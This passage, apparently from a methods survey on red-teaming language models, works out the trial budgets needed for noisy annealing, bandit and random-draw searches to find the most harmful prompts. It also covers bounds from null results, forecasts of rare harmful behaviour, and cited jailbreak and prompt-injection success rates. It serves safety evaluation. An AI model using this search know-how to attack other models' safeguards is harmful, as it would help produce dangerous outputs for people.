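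The drawback is that the penalty rule rejects more moves. Exact annealing always accepts a candidate that is just as harmful as the current prompt. The penalty rule accepts it with probability 2Φ(−s/(2T)), which falls roughly like exp(−s²/(8T²)) as the noise grows. With single scores at T = 0.02, this probability is about 10⁻¹⁸, so the search effectively stops. The search therefore needs some averaging of scores, and the next table shows how much helps at this temperature in the running example.

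| Noise relative to temperature (s/T) | Scores per prompt | Accepts an equally harmful prompt | Accepts a loss of 0.08 | Accepts a gain of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 62% | 1.8% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 79 | 32% | 1.7% | 92% |
| 3 | 35 | 13% | 1.0% | 56% |
| 5.6 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.06% | 3% |

Without the penalty, reducing the acceptance rate for the loss of 0.08 to 2.0% took about 2,000 scores per prompt. With the penalty, 79 scores give the correct balance between the two directions. Using still fewer scores eventually increases the number needed for each accepted move between equally harmful prompts, which is about 500 scores per prompt in the first row, 250 in the second, 260 in the third and 1,900 in the last.

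Ceperley and Dewing found a similar optimum by experiment. They simulated a particle in a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge, running ten million steps at each noise level. When they ignored noise equal to twice the temperature, the visiting frequencies were much too smooth, and applying the penalty restored the exact frequencies. The most efficient noise level was typically between one and three times the temperature.

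Suppose that a search of practical length lowers the temperature from 0.1 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, by the same factor at each step. Keeping the noise at twice the temperature then takes just under 50,000 trials in total, compared with 370,000 for fixed batches of 185. A search that follows Hajek's schedule with a barrier of 0.3 takes 3.3 million steps and about 450 million trials to reach T = 0.02. Noise then multiplies the number of steps by about 140, compared with 6.6 trillion in Bouttier and Gavra's bound. The remaining trials are mostly due to slow cooling, which none of these corrections speeds up. The penalty itself slows the search by at most a factor of about three at this noise level, because every acceptance probability stays above 32% of its exact value.

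The rule assumes that the searcher knows s, but a red-teamer has to estimate it, and it differs from prompt to prompt. Ceperley and Dewing derive a further penalty for this uncertainty. The penalty works well if the estimated variance of the averaged difference, divided by T², is at most a tenth of the number of scores per prompt. In the running example, this condition requires 12 scores per prompt at T = 0.1 and 56 at T = 0.02, which rules out the last two rows of the table. It also raises the number of trials in the 1,000-step search to about 60,000.

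Judge scores may not follow a bell curve either. If a prompt succeeds once in twenty attempts and the judge marks each response 0 or 1, ten scores will all be zero about 60% of the time. The estimated noise is then also zero, so the rule treats an imprecise average as exact. An older method by Kennedy, Kuti and Bhanot makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, but in Ceperley and Dewing's tests it tolerated noise of only 0.4 times the temperature. At T = 0.02, that means nearly 2,000 scores per prompt, which eliminates the saving.

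### Stopping as soon as the decision is clear

A fixed batch size wastes scores on easy comparisons, because if a candidate falls far behind in its first few scores, the rest will hardly change the outcome. Branke, Meisel and Schmidt (2007) used this idea in *Simulated annealing in the presence of noise* to develop SANE (simulated annealing in noisy environments). SANE uses sequential selection, a statistical method, to score two candidates only until it can decide between them with sufficient confidence. It significantly outperformed other annealing methods for noisy problems on a travelling salesperson problem with random elements.

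Stopping early can distort the acceptance probabilities. Bulgak and Sanders (1988) proposed accepting or rejecting a candidate once the difference is statistically significant. In *Improving Metaheuristic Efficiency for Stochastic Optimization by Sequential Predictive Sampling*, Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2024) object that this rule breaks the balance between the two directions of a move. In *Optimal Sampling for Simulated Annealing Under Noise*, Ball, Branke and Meisel (2018) solved the problem for normally distributed noise with a known standard deviation.

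Their method repeatedly scores both prompts once and adds the candidate's lead to a running total. The search rejects the candidate as soon as the total falls below zero. Let v be the variance of a single score difference. A total lead of c is exp(2gc/v) times as likely for a candidate with a true gain of g as for one with a true loss of g. If the search accepts when the total reaches v/(2T), this factor equals exp(g/T), the ratio that annealing requires. Totals usually overshoot the threshold, so the full rule includes a random element to correct for this. The formula that Schutte and colleagues print needs the sign of the lead reversed to match their definition of the lead.

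At T = 0.02 in the running example, a candidate needs a total lead of 3.125. Half of equally harmful candidates drop out after one pair of scores. On average, equally harmful candidates use between six and seven pairs and have a 7% to 8% chance of acceptance, so each accepted move takes roughly 90 pairs, compared with about 250 under the penalty rule.

On three planning problems, Schutte and colleagues compared a version of this sequential rule with annealing that evaluated every solution on 100 fixed scenarios. In surgery scheduling, the sequential rule with 25,000 evaluations either beat the cost that the fixed rule reached with 100,000 or came within about 2% of it on all four problem sizes.

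The sequential rule did less well on the other two problems, project scheduling and vehicle routing. A fixed set of only 10 scenarios beat it at most budgets, and the fixed set of 100 also beat it with a million evaluations. Schutte and colleagues suggest that their estimate of the variance may have been too inaccurate, or that differences on single scenarios were a poor guide to the true difference. Red-teamers would also have to estimate the variance, so a fourfold saving is possible but too uncertain to plan around.

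### Keeping the scores instead of discarding them

The methods so far discard all scores after each decision. The alternative is to store a running average for every prompt and update it whenever the search returns to that prompt. Prudius and Andradóttir (2005), in *Two Simulated Annealing Algorithms for Noisy Objective Functions*, showed that the number of scores per step can then stay constant however long the search runs. One of their algorithms uses the running averages in the acceptance rule, while the other uses only fresh scores. Both return the candidate with the highest running average, even if the search ends on a different one.

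This gets around Gutjahr and Pflug's observation that constant noise keeps a search from settling on the best prompt. The search may keep moving between prompts, but if it visits every prompt infinitely often, all the averages become exact and the highest one belongs to a best prompt. Prudius and Andradóttir prove that the search does visit every prompt infinitely often if the set of prompts is finite and the temperature falls slowly enough.

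Their numerical test illustrates that condition. They searched a grid of 2,500 points with two hills, the higher one about 7 units tall, under noise with a standard deviation of about 7. The version that moved only between adjacent points had to cool so slowly that its temperature was still about 61 after 10,000 steps. At that temperature, even a drop from the top of the higher hill to the valley barely lowers the chance that a move is accepted, so the search was close to a random walk. Versions that could propose any point on the grid did considerably better. The budget of 200,000 evaluations was also enough to evaluate every point 80 times.

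The most ambitious claim for this approach comes from Suhail Shah's *Making Simulated Annealing Sample Efficient for Discrete Stochastic Optimization*. Shah's algorithm takes one score per step and applies the annealing rule to running averages. With that rule alone, a good prompt with an unlucky first score might never be scored again, so the algorithm occasionally moves to the proposed neighbour regardless of the scores, with a probability that shrinks over time. Alternatively, the searcher can set aside a small part of the budget to score every candidate a certain number of times.

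Shah assumes a finite set in which edits connect all prompts, a single best prompt, and noise whose extreme values are at least as rare as under a bell curve. Scores between 0 and 1 satisfy the last condition. The result concerns regret, which is the total over all trials of the gap between the best prompt's true score and that of the prompt tried. After n trials, regret is at most of the order of

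n^(1 − g/(2c)),

where g is the gap between the best prompt and the runner-up, and c is the constant in the cooling schedule T = c/ln(k + 1). The average regret per trial therefore tends to zero, without any growth in the number of scores per step.

But the exponent is tiny for a large set of prompts. The proof requires c to exceed m* × (d + 4), where d is roughly the number of edits needed to cross the set. With 50-token prompts, one token changed per edit and a barrier m* of 0.3, c must exceed 16.2, which is 54 times Hajek's constant. After a million steps the temperature would still be about 1.2, which is larger than the whole range of the scores. Even if the best prompt scores 0.1 higher than the runner-up, halving the bound on average regret takes about 10⁹⁷ times as many trials.

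Shah proves a much better result for searches that can jump from any prompt to any other. Regret grows only as the logarithm of n, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the algorithm first scores every candidate about 16 ln(n)/γ² times, where γ must be smaller than the gap between the best two. With 1,000 prompts, a gap of 0.1, γ = 0.05 and the running example's noise, a run of 10 million trials uses about 6.4 million for these first scores. The earlier brute-force calculation, which scored all 1,000 prompts equally, needed 2.12 million scores in total to get within 0.1 of the best. Shah's experiments cover only this fully connected case, with 2, 10 and 50 candidates.

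### When the search never sees a prompt twice

Running averages help only if the search comes back to the same prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt has about five million neighbours that differ in one token, so a search that proposes them at random will almost never propose the same one twice. Exact repeats may be more common if a language model rewrites the prompts, but there is no reason to expect enough of them for useful averages.

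Shah's proof relies throughout on revisiting prompts. Its lower bound on the number of visits to each prompt contains the factor 1/K^d, where K is the number of prompts. Even for 1,000 prompts that are at most five edits apart, the bound guarantees each prompt one expected visit only after about 10³³ steps. Scoring every prompt first is also infeasible when there are 10²⁵⁰ of them.

The current prompt comes back at every step, and methods that need fresh errors rescore it each time. If a search has stayed on a prompt long enough to measure it well, it can score only the candidate. This halves both the variance of the difference and the number of prompts to score, so the same precision takes a quarter of the trials. But the reused scores are no longer independent of earlier decisions, so the penalty rule's proof of exact balance no longer applies. The current prompt may also have been accepted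 because of lucky scores, which stay in its average until later ones outweigh them.

The best way to deal with the lack of revisits is to pool scores over families of similar prompts, because a search that never repeats a wording can still return many times to the same general approach. Schutte and colleagues tested the closest method to this, though not on prompts. Their second method models each evaluation as the quality of a solution multiplied by the difficulty of a scenario, and estimates the difficulties from evaluations of earlier solutions. A new solution then needs fewer evaluations, because the search already has estimates of how hard the scenarios are. At the larger budgets, this method clearly outperformed the sequential rule without pooling in project scheduling and vehicle routing, while the two performed about equally well in surgery scheduling. A red-teamer could do the same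 when trying different framings on one list of harmful requests, some of which the target model refuses almost every time.

Pooling saves more scores when the prompts in a family are more similar. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 around a family average that is already well known. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.25, that average gives as much information about a new prompt in the family as (0.25/0.1)², or about six, scores of the prompt itself. This saving matters at high temperatures, where the search takes only a handful of scores per prompt, but it hardly matters once each prompt needs 79 or 108.

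Pooling also underestimates the exceptionally harmful prompts that the search is trying to find. If a prompt's true harmfulness is 0.3 above its family's average, an estimate that combines six of its own scores with that average will, on average, place it only about 0.15 above. Pooled scores can show which families to give more trials, but identifying a prompt that stands out from its family still requires scores for that prompt.

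## The case for random draws and a budget set by how rare the worst prompts are

The annealing budgets depend on facts about prompts that nobody knows, such as the barrier height and how often the search returns to the same prompt. Drawing prompts independently at random, for instance by giving a language model the same instruction repeatedly, removes the need for these facts. The budget then depends only on how often a draw produces a near-worst prompt. Devroye and Krzyzak's *Random Search Under Additive Noise* repeats a 1975 judgment that random search is nearly the best method for the worst-behaved problems but possibly the worst for the best-behaved ones.

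### How many prompts to draw

Suppose that scores are exact. If a share η of draws is near-worst, a single draw misses with probability 1 − η, and N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − η)^N. Setting this equal to δ gives

N = ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − η)).

In the running example, η is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 0.05, so N = 2.9957/0.0010005 = 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 draws. When η is small, N is about 3/η for 95% confidence and 4.6/η for 99%. The formula doesn't include the number of prompts in the set or the barrier height. The draws can run in parallel because none depends on another's result.

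The search guarantees only a prompt whose true score is at or above a threshold, and the very worst prompt may score far higher. The threshold is the score that only the top share η of prompts reaches, with each prompt weighted by its chance of being drawn. Lecchini-Visintini, Lygeros and Maciejowski (2009), in *Stochastic optimization on continuous domains with finite-time guarantees*, give the extreme case of a score that is 1 on a tiny share of the domain and 0 everywhere else. If that share is smaller than η, the threshold is 0, and every point satisfies the guarantee.

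Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee finding a prompt within ε of the worst on a finite budget, because such prompts may be arbitrarily rare, as Gong and Sellke (2023) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*. In the running example, we assume that 1 prompt in 1,000 is close enough to the worst.

### What noise adds

With noisy scores, the search can fail in two ways. It may never draw a near-worst prompt, or it may draw one and then return a different prompt that scored higher by luck. Giving each kind of failure half of δ raises the number of draws to ln(40)/0.0010005, or 3,688. As in the earlier brute-force calculation, the second kind cannot happen if all the averages are within ε/2 = 0.05 of the true scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes

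K = ln(4N/δ)/(2(ε/2)²) = 200 × ln(295,040),

or 2,519 scores for each prompt. The total is 3,688 × 2,519, about 9.3 million trials.

This scheme comes from the control theorist M. Vidyasagar. *On the approximate domain optimization of deterministic and expected value criteria*, by Lecchini-Visintini, Lygeros and Maciejowski, gives its condition with ε where it should have ε/2. That version requires only 630 scores per prompt, but the returned prompt may then trail by 0.2. The same number also happens to be enough for the full accuracy if the errors follow a bell curve with the running example's standard deviation of 0.25, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a standard deviation twice as large. The total would then be about 2.3 million scores.

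| Near-worst fraction η | Draws, exact scores | Draws, noisy scores | Scores per prompt | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 368 | 2,059 | 760,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,688 | 2,519 | 9.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 36,887 | 2,980 | 110 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 3,688,878 | 3,901 | 14 billion |

The total grows slightly faster than 1/η, so a wrong guess about η throws the budget off by roughly the same factor. The budget is much less sensitive to the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the total from 9.3 million to 15.4 million, whereas the same change can multiply Bouttier and Gavra's annealing bound by hundreds of millions. Even with convenient constants, that bound is below 9.3 million only if barriers are absent or very low.

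### How bandit methods avoid paying twice

Scoring every prompt 2,519 times is wasteful, because most of them will be clearly inferior after a few dozen scores. Deciding which prompt to score next is a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Each prompt is a machine (an "arm"), and each scored trial is one pull. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, studied the case in which there are too many arms to try them all. They use both tolerances from the guarantee above: η limits how hard the search looks for rare arms, and ε limits how hard it works to separate similar ones. Their algorithm works as follows:

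1. Draw ln(2/δ)/η prompts, which is 3,689 in the running example, and score each once.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each prompt's true score.
3. Score two prompts again: the one with the highest average, and the rival whose interval reaches highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rival's upper limit is no more than ε above the leader's lower limit.

The number of scores needed to rule out a prompt is inversely proportional to the square of how far it trails the leader. If nearly all the drawn prompts trail by 0.5 or more, about 100 scores each would be enough to rule them out, ignoring the extra scores needed to allow for checking the results repeatedly. That comes to about 370,000 trials, plus the trials needed to separate the leaders.

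A smaller δ still makes this algorithm do more of two things: draw prompts, so that a good one is among them, and score the leading candidates, so that the choice is safe. The bound on the number of trials therefore grows with the square of ln(1/δ). Aziz and colleagues left open whether the same is true of every method that draws all its prompts before comparing them.

Gong and Sellke removed the square by using the two phases for different purposes. The first phase draws a number of prompts proportional to ln(1/δ)/η, but the number of scores for each prompt depends only on η and ε. This phase estimates the threshold by finding the average score that a share of about 0.75η of the prompts exceed, and it doesn't choose a prompt. Some of the averages will be badly wrong, but a few bad averages hardly change the threshold.

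The second phase draws new prompts one at a time. It scores each one a number of times proportional to ln(1/(ηδ))/ε², and returns the first whose average is no more than ε/3 below the estimated threshold. This takes on the order of 1/η prompts on average, whatever δ is. Higher confidence thus requires more prompts in the first phase and more scores per prompt in the second, but never both at once. The expected number of trials is at most a constant times

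ln(1/δ) × ln(1/η)/(ηε²).

In the running example this expression equals about 2.1 million. Gong and Sellke don't specify the constant, so the result doesn't show that their method needs fewer than 9.3 million trials at 95% confidence. The possible saving at 95% is small anyway, because δ contributes only 3.0 of the 12.6 in ln(4N/δ), and removing it would save less than a quarter of the scores. The saving matters more at extreme confidence. With a failure probability of one in a million, scoring all prompts equally takes 72 million trials, 7.7 times as many as at 95%, whereas ln(1/δ) grows only by a factor of 4.6.

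### The least that any method needs

Aziz and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which Gong and Sellke restate in a simpler form. For some constant c, no method whose expected number of trials is at most

c × ln(1/δ)/(ηε²)

can keep the guarantee for every possible distribution of true scores. Without c, the expression is about 300,000 in the running example. It differs from the upper bound only by the factor ln(1/η) and the constants. The simpler form requires η and δ to be below 1/10, which they are here, and the threshold to be between 1/4 and 3/4, which may not hold if the worst prompts score 0.9. The hard case behind it has a share η of the prompts exactly at the threshold and all the others lower by ε.

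The original version has explicit constants. It sorts prompts by true score into bands that each contain a share η of the draws, and assumes that even the worst prompt's average is below the maximum possible score. Any band might turn out to contain the real worst prompts, so the search has to spend trials on nearly all of them. Outside the bands within ε of the threshold, the expected number of trials per band is at least

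ln(1/(4δ))/d,

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly scores distinguish that band from one slightly more harmful than the worst prompt.

Suppose the judge gives only 0 or 1, 1 prompt in 1,000 has an average harm of 0.5, and the rest average just below 0.4. Then d is about 0.081, and the 998 bands that count need about 20,000 trials in total. The true requirement for this hard case is therefore between 20,000 trials on average and 9.3 million, which is certainly enough. The lower bound applies only to methods that must work whatever the scores are. A searcher who knows something about which prompts are promising, such as that similar prompts score similarly, may need fewer trials.

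### Why a fixed budget is harder

The bandit results above bound the average length of a fixed-confidence search, which stops when it has enough evidence. Red-teamers more often have a fixed budget. Scoring every prompt the same number of times works with a fixed budget because the total, 9.3 million trials, is known in advance, but adaptive methods do worse with one. When early scores are misleading, a fixed-confidence search can continue, and such long runs are rare enough that they hardly raise the average. A fixed-budget search can't extend an unlucky run, so it needs a larger reserve of trials from the start.

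Gong and Sellke calculated the loss for very small δ. With N trials, the lowest achievable failure probability falls like exp(−cN/(ln N)²), where c depends on the threshold and ε, so the budget has to grow faster than ln(1/δ). Their proof uses prompts whose true scores are spread over a range, any of which can look good at first and then slowly look worse as scores accumulate. In this limit, the formula does not depend on the near-worst fraction, so its budget can be far too low in practice. With a threshold of 0.9 and the running example's ε and δ, it gives about 90 trials, although even exact scores require 2,995 draws.

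For a finite list of prompts with a single best one, the loss from fixing the budget instead of the confidence is known to be modest. Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, turn any suitable fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one. They divide the budget into equal stages and run the method in each, with an extremely small δ in the first stage and a larger one in each later stage. They cut off any run that exhausts its stage and return the answer of the first run that finishes on its own. This increases the number of trials only by logarithmic factors. Some such increase is unavoidable, since earlier work found cases where a fixed budget needs more trials by a factor of order ln K for K prompts. For 3,688 prompts, ln K is about 8.

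### Annealing with the same kind of guarantee

Annealing can also aim for the top share η instead of the exact optimum. In *Simulated Annealing: Rigorous finite-time guarantees for optimization on continuous domains* (2007), Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for any score between 0 and 1 on a bounded continuous domain. There the chance of hitting the exact optimum is usually zero after any finite number of steps, so they stop cooling at a finite temperature. In the long run, their search visits points in proportion to (score + a)^J, where J is the inverse of the temperature and a is a small positive offset. A point drawn with these frequencies satisfies the guarantee if

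J ≥ (1 + ε + a)/ε × [ln((1 − δ)/δ) + ln(1/η) + 2 ln((1 + a)/a)].

The version for noisy scores takes J fresh scores for every proposed point. If half of the running example's δ is reserved for the chance that the search has not yet settled, a = 0.15 gives J = 184. That is far fewer than the 2,519 scores per prompt that random draws need, and J grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues show that about ((1 + a)/a)^J × ln(40) steps are enough for an annealing search with uniformly random proposals to settle. With the figures above, that is about 10¹⁶³ steps even if the scores are exact, and no other offset brings it below 10⁴². But the proposals are independent random draws, so the first 2,995 have a 95% probability of including a near-worst point. Fewer steps may be enough for the search to settle, but the result gives no reason to prefer this kind of annealing to keeping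 the best of the draws.

They do find one favourable case, in which at least a share η of the domain ties for the highest score. The search then settles within 3,688 steps, which takes about 680,000 trials in total. But this rate holds for exact scores. If the tied points have a true score of 0.9 and single scores can reach 1, the limit from the same argument is about 19 million times as many steps, because a lucky batch of scores can keep the search at a mediocre point.

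### Random search that ignores the noise

Devroye and Krzyzak consider a search that scores each randomly drawn prompt once and keeps the one with the highest score. When the noise has the same distribution at every prompt, this search converges to the highest true score if the tail of the noise falls off faster than an exponential, as a bell curve's does. With heavier tails, convergence is no longer guaranteed, because a single huge error can outweigh any real difference between prompts.

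Convergence can be very slow even with bell-curve noise. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is at the top and the rest are just over 0.1 lower. With a standard deviation of 0.25, N must exceed 10¹³⁰ for the highest of N single scores to belong to a top prompt 95% of the time. The assumption of equal noise also fails for a judge whose scores stop at 1, since a mediocre prompt that sometimes scores 1 ties with the worst one. Devroye and Krzyzak prove that strategies that collect a growing number of scores per prompt and compare them by rank converge for every noise distribution that is the same for all prompts.

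They also consider searches that mix random draws with a local method. With exact scores, such a search still converges if random draws become ever rarer, as long as their total number keeps growing without limit. With one noisy score per prompt, convergence is guaranteed only if a fixed share of the draws remains random. The draw count above then still applies to the random draws. A red-teamer who uses annealing for 80% of the proposed prompts and random draws for 20% will have made 2,995 random draws after 14,975 proposals.

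### When the search finds nothing

The formula for N can also be used to bound the share of harmful responses when a search finds none. Suppose a red-teamer draws n prompts independently, takes one response to each, and the judge marks none of them as harmful. If a share p of such draws were harmful and the judge caught them all, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, p is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 draws and no hits, the bound is about 1 harmful draw in 1,000, so a million queries could still produce about a thousand harmful responses.

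If the judge catches only a share s of the harmful responses, the bound becomes 3/(ns). With s = 0.6, the 3,000 draws rule out only rates above 1 in 600. The value of s must hold for the kinds of harm that occur, since a judge that always misses one kind provides no bound on how often that kind occurs. False alarms matter only for searches that report hits.

A null result rules out the most when every trial uses a new prompt. Suppose some prompts draw a harmful response 10% of the time. If 3,000 different prompts get one trial each and none draws a harmful response, such prompts make up at most 1% of the distribution. If 60 prompts get 50 trials each, the same number of trials only rules out shares above 5%. Finding the worst prompt requires many scores for a few candidates, so a budget planned for one purpose works poorly for the other.

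The rule of three doesn't apply to the individual prompts in an adaptive search, because they are not independent draws. An annealing run may make 3,000 small edits to a prompt that the target model always refuses, and its result is then almost no evidence about other prompts. The independent unit is the whole run. If 60 runs from random starting points all find nothing, another such run has at most a 5% chance of finding something. With ten runs, the number of replicate audits that Jao and Lampinen ran for each combination, that chance could be as high as 26%.

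### Forecasting from tested to untested prompts

A null result does not distinguish a prompt that almost succeeded from one that never could. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that difference to predict how bad the worst of many untested queries will be. For each test query, they measure p, the probability that the model shows the behaviour. They then take the ten queries with the highest p, fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the query's rarity, and extend the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions.

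For the worst query, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest p is typically 0.001 among 100 queries and 0.01 among 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, two-thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.05, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 13% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits the whole distribution. Underestimates, the dangerous errors here, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

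Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a program can compute without sampling. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 on the same scale, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 0.5. But sampling 100 responses to each of 1,000 test queries takes 100,000 trials. Jones and colleagues suggest saving trials by dropping queries that are unlikely to be among the highest, as a bandit method does.

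The forecasts can also help to divide a red-teaming budget between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Using them to choose identified the option with the worse worst query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often correct. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. All these results assume that the untested queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and are at most a thousand times as numerous, and that nobody adapts the queries to the model.

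Measuring p takes the most samples, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed with importance sampling. The researchers alter the target model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate of harm. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. It needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't use it, and it saves few samples on prompts that often succeed.

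Their measurements also show how much a single response per prompt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 plainly harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Harmless-looking rewordings of the same requests changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to reliably predict the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained rewordings of mostly the same requests, which made the test easier than predicting for new requests.

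### The choice of distribution

All these guarantees are relative to the distribution the prompts are drawn from. Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues warn that Vidyasagar's guarantee can become a "self fulfilling prophecy", because the candidates are drawn from the same distribution that defines how rare the better ones are. A prompt generator reaches the top 0.1% of its own output after 2,995 draws, even if every prompt it can write is harmless. Choosing tokens uniformly at random could produce any of the 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens, but nearly all of them are gibberish, so η would be far too small for any budget.

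A null result also limits the harmful share under other, similar distributions. If no set of prompts is more than M times as likely under the new distribution as under the tested one, the bound on the harmful share rises from 3/n to 3M/n. A red-teamer who finds nothing harmful in 3,000 draws split equally among ten generators can therefore rule out harmful shares above 1% for each generator and for any mixture of them. This is useful for ordinary users if the generators together imitate what those users write.

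Random sampling is much less useful against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one prompt and can choose one that the generators would almost never produce. For that prompt M is practically infinite, so the bound is useless. Adaptive search is better at finding such prompts, and any harmful prompt it finds is real evidence, however rare. But Jones and colleagues note that optimisers can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss behaviour by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. Repeating the whole attack procedure from independent starts gives a bound for attackers who use that procedure with the same budget, but not for attackers with a better one.

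## What is being maximised: average harm or the worst response

The budgets for annealing and for random draws assume that a search ranks prompts by f(x), their average score. Red-teaming reports often give the highest single score instead, as Jao and Lampinen's audits do. The prompt with the highest single score can be harmless on average, and that score also depends on how many responses the search collected.

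### Three measures of one prompt

A searcher could try to maximise any of these, where S(x) is again the score from one trial:

- the mean score, f(x)
- the probability of a harmful response, p(x) = P[S(x) ≥ τ], where τ is the score at which a response counts as harmful
- the expected highest score among n responses, Mₙ(x) = E[max(S₁, …, Sₙ)]

The next table compares three made-up prompts, with exact scores and τ = 0.7. Prompt A's responses always score 0.5. Prompt B's responses score 0.8 in 30% of trials and 0.1 in the rest. Prompt C's responses score 1 in 5% of trials and 0 in the rest.

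| Prompt | Mean score | Chance of a harmful response | Expected highest of 10 | Expected highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.31 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.05 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Prompt A has the highest mean harm, and B is the most likely to draw a harmful response. C has the highest expected maximum over n responses, but only if n is at least 32. The mean is the right measure if harm adds up over many users, and the probability of a harmful response is right if all responses above the harm threshold are equally unacceptable. The expected maximum applies to a user who asks n times and keeps the worst answer.

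Methods that maximise a mean can also maximise p(x) if the program replaces each score with 1 when it reaches τ and 0 otherwise. The average of these values estimates p(x). Hoeffding's 185 trials still measure one prompt to within 0.1. The bell-curve shortcuts need more care because the standard deviation is now √(p(1 − p)), which varies with p. It equals the running example's 0.25 when p is about 7%, but it is 0.5 when p is 50%, and the same precision then takes four times as many trials as at 0.25.

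Estimating the maximum takes more responses than estimating the average. To treat the maximum as an average, the searcher has to count each batch of n responses as one trial, so 185 trials with n = 100 take 18,500 responses for a single prompt. If the judge gives only yes-or-no scores, the searcher can use fewer responses by estimating p, the chance that a single response is harmful. The chance of at least one harmful response in n is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with p, so the prompt with the highest p is also the worst for every n. But a small error in p can cause a large error in this chance. If p is 1%, the chance over 100 responses is 63%, and knowing it to within 0.1 requires knowing p to within about 0.0027, which takes about 5,200 responses.

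### The maximum rises with the budget

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how mixing these two measures confuses comparisons between attack methods. In one published comparison, one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. These percentages measure different things, since a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

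Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest sampling temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because many requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, while others succeeded less often. Suppose half the requests always fail and the other half succeed 40% of the time. The average is 20%, and about half the requests succeed at least once in 49 attempts. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the average is the same, but almost all of them succeed at least once.

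Developers' own figures show the same dependence on the number of attempts. VentureBeat cited tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, from Anthropic's system card (its safety document) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost exactly 100%. The chances must therefore differ between the cases tested, or repeated attempts must tend to fail together. Either way, the single-attempt rate doesn't determine the 200-attempt rate. In a later comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported rates for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single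 score.

One branch of bandit theory aims to maximise the highest observed value. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) traces the problem to Cicirello and Smith in 2005. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) compares the highest value a strategy finds in n trials with the highest value expected from always choosing the best arm for that purpose. *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022) explains that a good strategy looks for the arm with the heaviest tail, the one most likely to produce extreme values, instead of the arm with the highest mean. With the three made-up prompts and 100 trials, an ordinary bandit method would favour A and an extreme one C. This goal suits noisy judges badly because it treats every observed value as real, so a harmless response that the judge scores 1 by mistake counts as a complete success.

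A search for the single worst response can at least prove that a harmful response is possible. If the target model has given detailed help with a crime once, the red-teamer knows that it can, whatever its average behaviour and however much its responses vary. The judge may still have scored that response wrongly, so the red-teamer should spend any further money on checking the score.

### How much responses to the same prompt vary

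Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this variation for harmful requests. Larsen gave 876 requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four sampling temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. With the temperature fixed at 0, the share was 5% to 12%, and at 1.0 it was 13% to 24%.

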